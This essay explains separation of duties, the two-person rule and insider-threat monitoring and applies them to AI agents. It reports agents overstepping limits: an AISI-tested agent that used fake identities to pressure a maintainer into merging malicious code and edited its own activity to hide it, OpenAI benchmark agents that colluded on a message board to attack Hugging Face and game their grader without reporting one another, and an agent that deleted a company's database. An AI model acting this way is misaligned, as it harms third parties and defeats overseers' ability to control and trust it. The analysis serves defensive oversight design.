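Dividing a task also does less against people who work together. ACFE reports a median loss of $324,000 for frauds with three or more perpetrators, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. Colluding staff can approve one another's work, although a larger fraud may also need more people. Gardner and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle department who, with three accomplices, issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licenses over five years. Applicants paid one member of the group in the parking lot and then went inside, where another processed them.

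ACFE's sample, like the cases that Gardner and colleagues collected, leaves out frauds that a control prevented and frauds that nobody found. ACFE does compare victims that had each of 18 controls with victims that didn't. The median loss was $84,000 where managers reviewed the work and $186,000 where they didn't, but organizations that review work probably differ in other ways too. Separation of duties isn't one of the 18 controls, so these figures don't show how much fraud it prevents.

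### How the split wears away

A checker can approve work without checking it, and the records look the same either way. Someone who has seen 400 correct invoices in a row expects the next one to be correct and may start signing after a glance at the total. Adding another checker doesn't always help, because each may assume that the other has read the invoice.

Small organizations often don't have enough people to split a task. Among the fraud victims in ACFE's data, managers reviewed the work at only 41% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 79% of larger ones. False or inflated bills were also more common in the small organizations (28% of cases against 18%), as was tampering with checks and payments (18% against 8%). The owner of a small firm can open the bank statements, or require the bookkeeper to take two weeks off while someone else does the job and might find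 anything the bookkeeper was hiding. Only 8% of the small victims rotated jobs or made vacations mandatory.

Organizations of any size make exceptions in emergencies. If a website fails at three in the morning and the only engineer awake knows how to fix it, waiting for a reviewer may do more harm than a bad fix would. Many teams let the engineer go ahead and review the change the next day. This is reasonable, but a later review can discover harm, not prevent it. People also learn that they can avoid prior review by calling a change urgent.

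### Which steps an agent can take

An AI agent could do some of the work at each of the hotel's four steps. It could look up the supplier in a company register, match the invoice with the order and delivery note, prepare the payment and compare the bank statement with the books. A mistake usually does little harm if somebody else has to act on the work and checks it first.

The hotel should not let the agent take the step that takes effect at once and is hard to reverse, which here is releasing the money. For a software team, the equivalent is merging a change. Changing a supplier's bank details needs the same protection, even though it looks clerical, because later payments will go to the new account. In a common fraud, someone poses as a supplier and writes to a company to announce a new account.

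If four copies of one model took the four jobs, the hotel would lose much of the benefit of having four workers, because a forged delivery note that one copy accepts may well fool the others. A payment system that checks only whether different accounts prepared and released a payment would accept two copies of the same model. To apply the Clark-Wilson rules to agents, the system would also need to check which model is behind each account.

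Anyone dividing a task among agents also needs to know who instructs them. A three-person firm whose bookkeeper handles payments alone could have an agent prepare them and the bookkeeper release them, a division of work the firm couldn't afford before. But if she can tell the agent which invoices to prepare and what to write on them, she still controls the whole payment, and anyone reading the records would now think two workers had handled it. Similarly, an agent that writes the payment software shouldn't be able to run it on real accounts or change the list of who is allowed to.

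The checker at the deciding step can be a person, a program or another model. A program can compare the account number on an invoice with the one on file, and a story about an urgent delivery won't change the result. It wouldn't flag $18,000 as a strange price for 40 sheets, but a person might. A model from another developer could also look for oddities, though it may share some of the first model's weaknesses. For payments, it makes sense to have a program check everything that has an exact answer and a person check the rest.

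### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get past a human reviewer during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

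AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, was responsible for 17, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but only its maintainers can merge one. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

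The maintainer refused, and although the agent could write the code, argue for it and invent people to support it, it couldn't approve the change in the maintainer's place. If the project had merged any change that enough accounts approved, the fake identities might have been enough to get the code in. Separation of duties depends on whether the system can tell different people apart and whether at least one of them is willing to refuse.

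One refusal doesn't tell us how often maintainers would refuse. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. The conditions were also unusual. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, so the account depends mostly on AISI's own investigation. AISI plans an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

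An employee who proposes a fraud to a colleague risks being reported. But in AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. An organization that divides a task among agents can't count on the reluctance that keeps many employees from joining a colleague's scheme.

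### When agents produce more than people can read

The maintainer had one suspicious proposal to consider. Reviewers who work with agents may have hundreds. Suppose each of five engineers can spend four hours a day on review, and a careful review takes 40 minutes. Together they can review

5 × 240 ÷ 40 = 30 changes a day.

If agents submit 150, the engineers can leave 120 of them waiting, or they can cut the time for each to

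5 × 240 ÷ 150 = 8 minutes.

Every change would still have a second person's approval, and a manager who only counted approvals would see no problem.

Real investigations can involve many more runs. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 23,500 hours, or roughly 13 working years, to review the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched for break-ins. AISI had only 122 runs to examine after its incident and still combined automated scanning with expert reading.

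The simplest remedy is to let the agents submit only as much as the reviewers can read. This keeps the check intact but gives up much of the speed that made the agents attractive. A team that won't accept that can sort the changes by how much damage they could do and save careful review for the dangerous ones. The agent shouldn't do the sorting, because it could avoid review by calling its own change minor. A fixed rule can do some of it, for example by requiring a person to review every change to the payment code. Even so, an agent could split a harmful change into several small ones that each look harmless.

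Automated tests can reject changes that break something obvious before a person spends time on them. A second model can also read all 150 changes and send the ones that look suspicious to a person. No person then reads the rest, and if the second model is a copy of the one that wrote the changes, it may miss the same problems.

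## The two-person rule and the need for independent people

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a dangerous act or to carry it out together. Organizations use it when they can't sensibly divide the act into steps for different people, as separation of duties requires. For example, a technician who opens the casing of a warhead, or an administrator who types a command on a server full of secret files, does the dangerous part in a single step.

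### Who counts as a second person

The US military applies a strict version of the rule to nuclear weapons. The *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, revised 2022), a US Air Force instruction, requires "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone, around weapons and their critical components. The stated aim is to give a person acting alone as few chances as possible to commit "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and to detect any chances that remain. The rule therefore covers a loyal technician who skips a checklist step as well as a saboteur.

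Under the two-person rule, each member of the team must hold a certificate of reliability from a vetting program, know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed the training, and be assigned to this particular job. Each must also be able to "promptly detect" a wrong act. The rule would achieve little without this last condition, because a guard who doesn't know the correct wiring steps wouldn't notice a wrong one.

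The instruction also bars two people who hold only interim certificates from forming a team, and it bars the staff who control entry to a zone from serving as partners for anyone inside it. A full team of two must escort any visitor who doesn't qualify.

Both members must step in immediately to stop a wrong act. They must also report a violation if someone alone in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing. The US Air Force lets one member of a larger team go to the lavatory out of sight of the others, as long as there is nothing in there to tamper with. Under its policy, an emergency that threatens people or the weapon can justify breaking the rule, but a war exercise can't.

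In some places the equipment enforces the rule. *Two-man rule*, a reference page on nuclear command, explains that launching a missile from an American silo requires turning two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Some doors at missile sites have two combination locks, and no one on the team may know both combinations.

The rule's official purpose has become more modest. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* quotes the 2013 version, which was meant "to make sure" that a lone individual could not do such a thing. The current version is meant to minimize and detect opportunities to do it, which is more accurate because a partner can look away.

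In 2013, Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for its system administrators. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as one, had recently given journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. Administrators type harmless commands all day, and having a colleague watch every one doubles the cost of the job. The colleague may also come to hate the work. It makes more sense to require the second person only for a few acts, such as copying large numbers of files to a portable drive.

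### The arithmetic of a second person

The two-person rule works only if most of the people who might serve are trustworthy. They also have to be independent of one another, so that corrupting two of them is about twice as hard for an outsider as corrupting one, and so that they are unlikely to plot together. Organizations can support this independence by choosing partners at random, because an outsider then doesn't know which two people to approach.

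Let *p* be the probability that one person betrays the organization when given a particular opportunity. Let *r* be the correlation between the two people, which is 0 if their decisions are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. The probability that both betray is

rp + (1 − r)p².

To see why, suppose that with probability *r* a shared cause determines both people's choices, such as a blackmailer threatening them both. In that case, both betray with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *r* they decide separately, and both betray with probability *p* × *p*.

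If one person in a thousand would betray, so that *p* = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Correlation (r) | Probability that both betray |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the correlation *r* is 1, the second person adds no protection. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small for any personnel department to measure, makes a joint betrayal eleven times as likely as it would be if the two people were independent.

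Correlation also reduces the benefit of choosing better people. Halving *p* cuts the chance of a joint betrayal to a quarter if the two people are independent, but only to about half if *r* is 0.1. An organization that has already vetted its staff carefully may therefore gain more by pairing people who have different bosses and don't know each other than by vetting them again.

The formula leaves out inattention. Suppose the two people are fully independent, but a loyal partner fails to notice one wrong act in five. The chance that the first person betrays and gets away with it is then about 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000, which is about 200 times the one in a million in the table. The Air Force requires that a partner be able to detect a wrong act promptly. This addresses part of the problem, but a capable partner can still get bored and miss one.

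### When extra people make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding security forces could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, which fs.blog quotes him as defining as "a fault that causes all the components to fail". For example, any new guard might be working for the attackers, and one such guard may be able to disable the defense from inside. The second is shirking, where each guard relaxes because the others are watching. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

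Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out Sagan's model of shirking with numbers. A single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of everyone. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, a force of *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If two guards each have a 60% chance of paying attention, independently of each other, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them is. With three guards at 45% each, that chance is 83%. With four at 30% each, it is 76%, and with six guards, nobody is paying attention.

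These figures depend heavily on how the model represents shirking. When Bunn has each new guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it gets close to 100%. He points out that no public data show which curve is right. He also notes that a larger force can do things a small one can't, including running a two-person rule, and that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work under a three-man rule.

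*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security system as guards are added and finds support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode errors could make extra guards harmful, and shirking made that effect worse. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's assumptions, it can only show what follows from them and doesn't measure how much real guards shirk.

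None of this is a strong argument against adding a second person. Even in Sagan's pessimistic model, going from one guard to two raises effectiveness from 75% to 84%, and effectiveness starts to fall only with a third. But two independent guards who didn't shirk would reach 94%, so the second guard adds less than half of the expected benefit.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes two ways that failures can be linked. In a cascading failure, one failure causes another, as when a corrupt guard recruits his partner. In a common-cause failure, something external causes both, as when the same bad training leaves two guards unable to recognize a bomb. Keeping partners apart helps prevent cascading failures, but it doesn't remove a cause they already share.

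### Two copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so their failures share a very large common cause. Whether a second copy helps depends on what has gone wrong with the first.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two copies can produce different work from the same instructions. Suppose that an agent preparing payments drops a digit from one account number in 200, purely by chance. If a second copy reads the invoice afresh and misses or repeats such a slip equally rarely, an error gets through in about one payment in

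200 × 200 = 40,000.

For slips like this, a second copy may be nearly as good as a second clerk, and much cheaper.

A disposition is different. It is a tendency in the parameters that inclines every copy the same way in the same kind of situation, such as a tendency to treat any message marked urgent as authorized. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that training has left the model with a harmful disposition, and that a copy with this disposition acts on it half the time. One copy then causes harm with probability 1 in 2,000. Both copies go wrong with probability

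1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 4,000.

The second copy has halved the risk. Two independent people, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of betraying, would have cut it to 1 in 4 million. In the earlier formula, the copies have a correlation of about 0.5, even though each decides whether to act by a separate coin toss. If a copy with the disposition always acted on it, the correlation would be 1, and a thousand copies would be no safer than one.

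The two-person rule also assumes that corrupting two people is harder than corrupting one. This assumption fails for copies of the same AI model, because an attacker who has fooled one copy with a false story can try the same story on the next with no extra effort.

The deployer can make copies less alike by giving them different jobs and information. One copy might be told to finish the work, and another only to find faults in it. This could help if the harmful behavior comes from the pressure to finish. It is less likely to help if the reviewer has the same blind spot as the worker, because different instructions don't change the parameters the copies share.

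### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different developers is an obvious way to get more independence. Researchers have measured how often such models give the same wrong answers, mostly on multiple-choice tests.

The largest of these comparisons, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), used three datasets with 349, 71 and 20 models. On the first two, which came from public leaderboards, it measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. It found substantial agreement overall, and more between models with shared characteristics. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of theirs. A buyer looking for variety couldn't have learned from the labels that these two offered almost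 none.

More accurate models also tended to make more correlated errors, which complicates the choice of a reviewer. A strong model is better at finding mistakes, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to agree with another strong model.

The problem also occurs in professional work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models alone are unlikely to explain the vote's lower score, because fifteen models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

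A smaller test supports the same conclusion with less certainty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. The two companies' models gave most of their shared wrong answers with high confidence, averaging about 0.85 out of 1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The comparison is exploratory, and one of its results rests on only 12 questions and isn't statistically significant.

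These figures can understate how useful a second model is, because some of them count only the questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, but only two of those questions are the same, and on those two they pick the same wrong answer. Their agreement when both are wrong is 100%, yet each would have disagreed with eight of the other's ten mistakes.

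*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that fits the two-person rule better. It takes five answers to a question from each of two models and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. It divides the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one answer is wrong. The invented example has one answer per question, so the result is 2 ÷ 18, or about 11%. Anyone choosing a second model as a reviewer needs this sort of figure for the task the models will actually do.

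Even that would only measure mistakes on test questions. Two models could share many mistakes about Colombian law because they learned from the same websites, and still differ in whether they would help another agent hide a theft. They could also make different mistakes and both be willing to help. So nobody can use a figure like 87% as *r* in the formula for betrayal.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

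An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some evidence of how AI agents behave, rather than how they answer test questions. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark, where each had to break into a program by exploiting one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

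According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that got stuck noticed traces of one another in a software store they all used, and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their work, so they could trick it into passing them.

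The other 500 can't be counted as having refused. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active during it. More than 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. If OpenAI had picked one of these agents at random to approve another's next move, the chance of picking one that stayed out of the attack would have been less than one in ten.

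The agents often recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were carrying out the attack, and concluded, "We should continue." Another identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. A third obtained a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, considered the risk too great and limited what it did, but kept using other stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did.

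Something like a two-person rule worked once during the attack. An agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it first asked the other agents for their consent. A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. METR thinks the vetoing agent was likely part of the attack too. A second copy could therefore stop the first from taking a particular step while still taking part in the project that motivated it.

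Both of Yellman's kinds of linked failure fit the incident. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of them had the same parameters. Many also had the same kind of impossible task and the same mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score it. The message board then let one agent's discovery affect the others. After one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation rose from about 20% of the active agents to over 90%. The figures don't show how many agents would have joined without encouragement, because the discovery also made the attack more promising for each agent separately.

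The board also led some agents to volunteer for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. The two-person rule relies on partners being reluctant to sacrifice themselves for each other's schemes. Human conspirators sometimes do, but usually for friends or a cause, whereas these agents did it for strangers they had met hours earlier.

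METR's figures are estimates. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI also switched off its filters against cyber misuse for the tests. Those conditions affect how likely the attack was, but they don't make the copies more independent.

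### Mixing models and adding people

Models from different developers are probably more independent than copies of one model, because they have different parameters and an outsider has to find a message that works on both. In the formula, lowering *r* from 1 to 0.1 makes a joint betrayal about ten times less likely, which would be well worth the price of a second supplier. But nobody has measured *r* for betrayal between real models, and the test results are a reason not to assume it is close to zero.

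How the deployer combines the models also matters. The two-person rule gives each member a veto, whereas a vote lets a majority overrule a member who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule requiring all of them to agree would have let a wrong answer through on at most 1.6%. But it would also have blocked the correct answer whenever even one model got the question wrong. A veto therefore suits rare, irreversible acts, where someone has time to look into each disagreement, but not routine work such as processing invoices.

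A reviewer that starts out independent may not stay independent. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, most of which came from the other model, and found that the reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change and had given it a harmless description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent look at the case, and it suggested that the first review might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch a reviewing agent lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

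One remedy is to show the reviewer only the proposed action and the files it affects, without the first agent's explanation, and to give the two no other way to communicate. The reviewer would then miss useful evidence, since many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. A deployer could use two reviewers, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and let either stop the action.

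A human reviewer doesn't share a model's parameters, and a message that works on every copy of a model won't necessarily work on a person. A person is probably the most independent partner available for guarding against a harmful disposition that training has left in a model. But the Air Force's conditions still apply. A person who can't follow what the agent is doing can't promptly detect a wrong act, and someone who relies on the agent's own summary tends to repeat its mistakes. METR's investigators ran into this problem when their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand or check, and the investigators had to defer to it to a substantial extent.

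An AI agent can also act too quickly for a second person to stop it. Two technicians working on a warhead can see each other's hands, and one can shout before the other turns the screwdriver. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so a person watching its screen couldn't have stopped it. For an agent, the two-person rule has to work like the two keys in the silo, with the system holding a deletion until a person approves it with a credential that the agent can't read.

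## Monitoring at work and the arithmetic of false alarms

An organization can require a second person's approval for a few dangerous acts, but not for every file someone opens. For most work, it lets people proceed without approval, keeps records and searches them for signs of trouble. Monitoring therefore often detects harm only after it has begun, though early detection can keep a small theft from becoming a large one.

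### What goes into the records

Computers keep logs of events, such as which account signed in, when and from which machine. Gardner and colleagues list about 40 sources that an organization can use to look for insider threats. Some, such as file-access logs, show what people open. Others show data leaving the organization through email, printers or USB drives. The list also includes records that have little to do with computers, such as door-badge records, travel reports, disciplinary files and anonymous reports from colleagues.

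What an organization can detect also depends on where it collects data. Monitoring the network is cheaper than monitoring every computer, and it captures activity such as emails, web browsing and access to shared files. But an employee who copies a file from her laptop to a USB drive sends nothing over the network, so only software on the laptop can record it.

Many records mean little until someone combines them. A login from an employee's desk at noon looks normal unless the badge records show that he isn't in the building. Gardner and colleagues describe an employee who disabled her organization's antivirus program, installed malicious software, used it to get into her supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on a critical server. The organization treated these as isolated events and investigated none of them. Many organizations now use software that gathers logs in one place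 and searches them for such combinations.

A log is of little use if the person it records can edit it, and administrators often can. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend that administrators have no control over auditing. A small firm with a single administrator can still give the logs to a manager or an outside reviewer. It also helps to copy each entry immediately to a separate machine that the administrator can't log in to.

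AI agents need the same separation. During the AISI tests, the agent that tried to get malicious code into a public project edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The program that carries out an agent's commands should write the log, and the agent should have no way to change it. Many organizations don't seem to do this yet. According to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a US government bulletin found that 44% of surveyed organizations had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing. The article's author works for a security company, but the figure comes from the government.

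American companies that the government allows to handle classified information, known as cleared contractors, have a legal duty to run an insider-threat program. They come under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), whose *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), dated 20 May, summarizes the current minimum standards. A contractor must have a written plan and appoint a senior official to run the program. The official must be an employee and a US citizen, and must hold a security clearance as high as the facility's. The program must gather, combine and report signs of insider threat, and the contractor must cover it in an annual self-inspection. All cleared employees must complete awareness training before they see classified information and again every year. They must also report anything that might affect a colleague's eligibility for access.

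The letter has no legal force of its own, because the duties come from a federal regulation. Its summary of the minimum standards doesn't specify which computer logs to collect and puts more emphasis on people noticing and reporting things.

### Learning what is normal

To recognize unusual behavior, an organization needs a baseline, a description of what is usual. For a payroll clerk, this might include her working hours, the folders she opens and how many records she downloads in a week. The organization has to decide how long to observe her before setting the baseline. If it watches for only one week, and that happens to be the week of the annual accounts, it will mistake a rush for normal work. But the longer it watches, the more likely it is to include misconduct in the baseline.

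Gardner and colleagues describe a senior financial analyst who went to his employer's offices every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a USB drive. His employer had noticed the visits and thought he was hardworking. It had disabled USB drives on nearly all its computers, but he found one it had missed. Over two years, he took and sold more than two million records.

Comparing the analyst with his own past behavior might not have exposed him, because after a few months the Sunday downloads were normal for him. Comparing him with other analysts would have been more useful, as long as they weren't also downloading on Sundays.

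*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, used at Google since 2018, that combines both kinds of comparison. The system scores each access by how poorly it fits the employee. It represents the employee by role, team, projects and meetings, and a document mainly by who has opened it before. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the two lists. The score is low when an engineer opens her own team's design document, and high when someone in advertising who has never worked with the phone team opens the plans for an unreleased phone.

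Google had too few real attacks to train the system on, so it made artificial ones by pairing employees with accesses that weren't theirs. It assumed that nearly everything in the real logs was innocent. To test what would happen if that assumption were wrong, the researchers added simulated attacks to the training data and labeled them as normal. The system could still find some of the attacks after 16 repetitions, but after 256 it did worse than picking events at random.

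### From an alert to an investigation

An alert means only that some activity crossed a threshold. The analyst who receives it usually starts by looking for an innocent explanation. The employee may have joined a new project or may be covering for a sick colleague, or a program may be misconfigured. If the employee opened another team's confidential file, the analyst can check whether the two teams are working together.

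If nothing explains the activity, the analyst looks at what else the employee did before and after it. Gardner and colleagues report that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving. They recommend that the personnel department notify the insider-threat team of every resignation, so that security staff can review at least the previous 90 days of the employee's activity and monitor what the employee does next. Most of the people they review will have resigned because they found another job.

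The team usually has to involve the personnel and legal departments before anyone confronts an employee. Gardner and colleagues advise organizations to tell staff about system monitoring, and to write down the rules and apply them to everyone, partly to avoid the appearance of discrimination. Analysts can grow careless after seeing many false alarms, as invoice checkers do after seeing many correct invoices, so some managers limit such work to about a third of a person's time.

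### How insiders are actually caught

Automated monitoring of transactions or data exposes few of the frauds that investigators study. In ACFE's 2026 data, it exposed 3% of cases and surveillance exposed another 2%, while tips exposed 43%. Internal audits exposed 15% and reviews by managers 13%, and 4% came to light by accident.

Automated monitoring exposed few of the frauds, even though 49% of the victim organizations had some form of proactive data monitoring. If every automated discovery came from these organizations, monitoring would still have exposed only about 6% of their cases. But the frauds it exposed had typically lasted seven months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips. Monitoring may find fraud sooner, or it may find the kinds of fraud that show up early. ACFE's data can't show which.

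Organizations that rely on tips will have a problem if they replace staff with agents, because many tips come from employees and copies of a model may not report one another. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reported the others. Customers and suppliers could still complain about an agent. In ACFE's data, 21% of tips came from customers and 11% from suppliers.

Google has tested its detector more realistically than most. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. They chose their own methods. When analysts could examine ten people a day, in a company of more than 100,000 employees, the system led them to three or four of the 15. This count assumes that analysts recognize every attacker they examine.

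The system missed 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers, but finding more would have required examining many more innocent people. Kantchelian and colleagues accept this trade-off and acknowledge that the system can't catch an employee who misuses only the files that belong to her own job. Google can't publish the data, so nobody outside the company can check the results.

Most other researchers have no such company to experiment on, so they use simulated employees. The standard collection, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), is the CERT dataset, which contains simulated logins, emails, web visits and file use. Its makers, Glasser and Lindauer, explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) how they generated such data and what was wrong with it. In one scenario they describe, an employee becomes unhappy after layoffs, starts arriving late and uploads company documents to Dropbox. A detector that flags lateness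 may well catch this employee, but only because the simulation makes unhappy employees arrive late.

Such data can show whether a detector finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those users are more likely to be thieves. Glasser and Lindauer concede that they had no comparable real data and chose most of their settings ad hoc. Their simulated logs were also much tidier than the real ones that detectors later had to handle.

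Tests on simulated data probably make detectors look better than they are. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that the simulated employees' innocent activity is so predictable that these tests may underestimate false alarms. *Chimera* (2025) similarly links the lack of realistic data to frequent false alarms and poor performance in organizations new to the detector. *Chimera* and *OrgForge-IT* offer newer simulations, and *OrgForge-IT* is meant to add features that the CERT data lack, such as workplace chat and attempts to deceive staff. More realistic data would help, but a simulation still depends on its makers' ideas of how malicious employees behave.

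### Nine guilty employees among 109 alarms

Even a detector that works as well as its makers claim will mostly flag innocent people if malicious insiders are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The number of correct alarms is

10 × 0.9 = 9,

and the number of false ones is

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

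Of the 109 people flagged, only nine are malicious, or about 8%. The detector also misses one malicious employee.

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent employees, but about 92% of the employees it flags are innocent, because the company has 999 innocent employees for every malicious one. The 1% figure therefore doesn't mean that a flagged employee is 99% likely to be guilty.

The company can get more from its alarms by reducing the false ones or by requiring two different signs before anyone investigates.

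| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Flagged employees who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | about 47% |
| Requires two independent alarms like the first | about 8 | about 1 | about 89% |

The last row shows why combining records is worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the two alarms are independent, so that an innocent employee who sets off one is no more likely than other innocent employees to set off the second. Real alarms often aren't independent. An employee working late to meet a deadline may set off one by logging in at midnight and another by downloading many files.

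The number of false alarms also depends on how often the company checks. If the detector reassesses every employee each day, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms a day. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, analysts receive 10,000 alerts a day and will soon start ignoring them.

### The same detector and 10,000 copies

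Now suppose that the company replaces its staff with 10,000 copies of one model and that the detector works equally well on them. If the model is not misaligned, the company can expect about 100 alarms, all of them false. If it is misaligned and every copy shows it, the detector raises about

10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

alarms. Chance can't explain so large a difference, and the company can conclude that the model is misaligned without working out which copies the detector missed.

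By contrast, if 9,000 of 10,000 human employees set off alarms, the security team would sensibly assume the detector was broken. An alarm about one employee is usually weak evidence about another. But copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so each alarm is also evidence about the model as a whole, and the company can pool the alarms.

Pooling works much less well when misconduct is rare. Suppose that the model is misaligned but only one copy in 1,000 acts on it during the period. Ten copies then misbehave and the detector catches nine of them, while 1% of the other 9,990 set off false alarms. The total is about 109, compared with 100 for a model that isn't misaligned. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance, is

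√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10.

An innocent model would produce 109 or more alarms about one time in five, so the company can't tell from the number of alarms whether a model is innocent.

More data would help the company tell the two models apart, but only if it knows the false-alarm rate very accurately. If the company repeats this for 12 days, the innocent model should produce about 1,200 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 34, and the misaligned one about 1,307. Chance alone would rarely explain such an excess. But if the detector wrongly flags 1.09% of innocent copies instead of 1%, an innocent model will produce just as many alarms as the misaligned one. A new type of customer request could easily change the rate by that much.

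Copies of a model can also share innocent habits. If the model usually compresses files before moving them, and the detector treats compression as a sign of theft, thousands of copies may set it off while doing honest work. The conclusion from 9,000 alarms therefore depends on having measured the false-alarm rate on copies of a model doing similar work, rather than on employees.

Reading the alarms works better than counting them. Nine of the 109 alarms are real. If an investigator picks 10 at random, the chance that at least one is real is about 59%, and with 30 it is about 95%. If the alarms were about employees, the investigator would have to find all nine offenders, because catching one doesn't stop the other eight. With copies, one confirmed case is a reason to stop or restrict all 10,000. This assumes that the investigator recognizes real misconduct, which can be hard if the copy hides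 it well.

Very rare misconduct is even harder to detect. Anthropic searched runs for break-ins and found unauthorized access in about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would contain less than half a case on average, but the detector would still raise about 100 false alarms.

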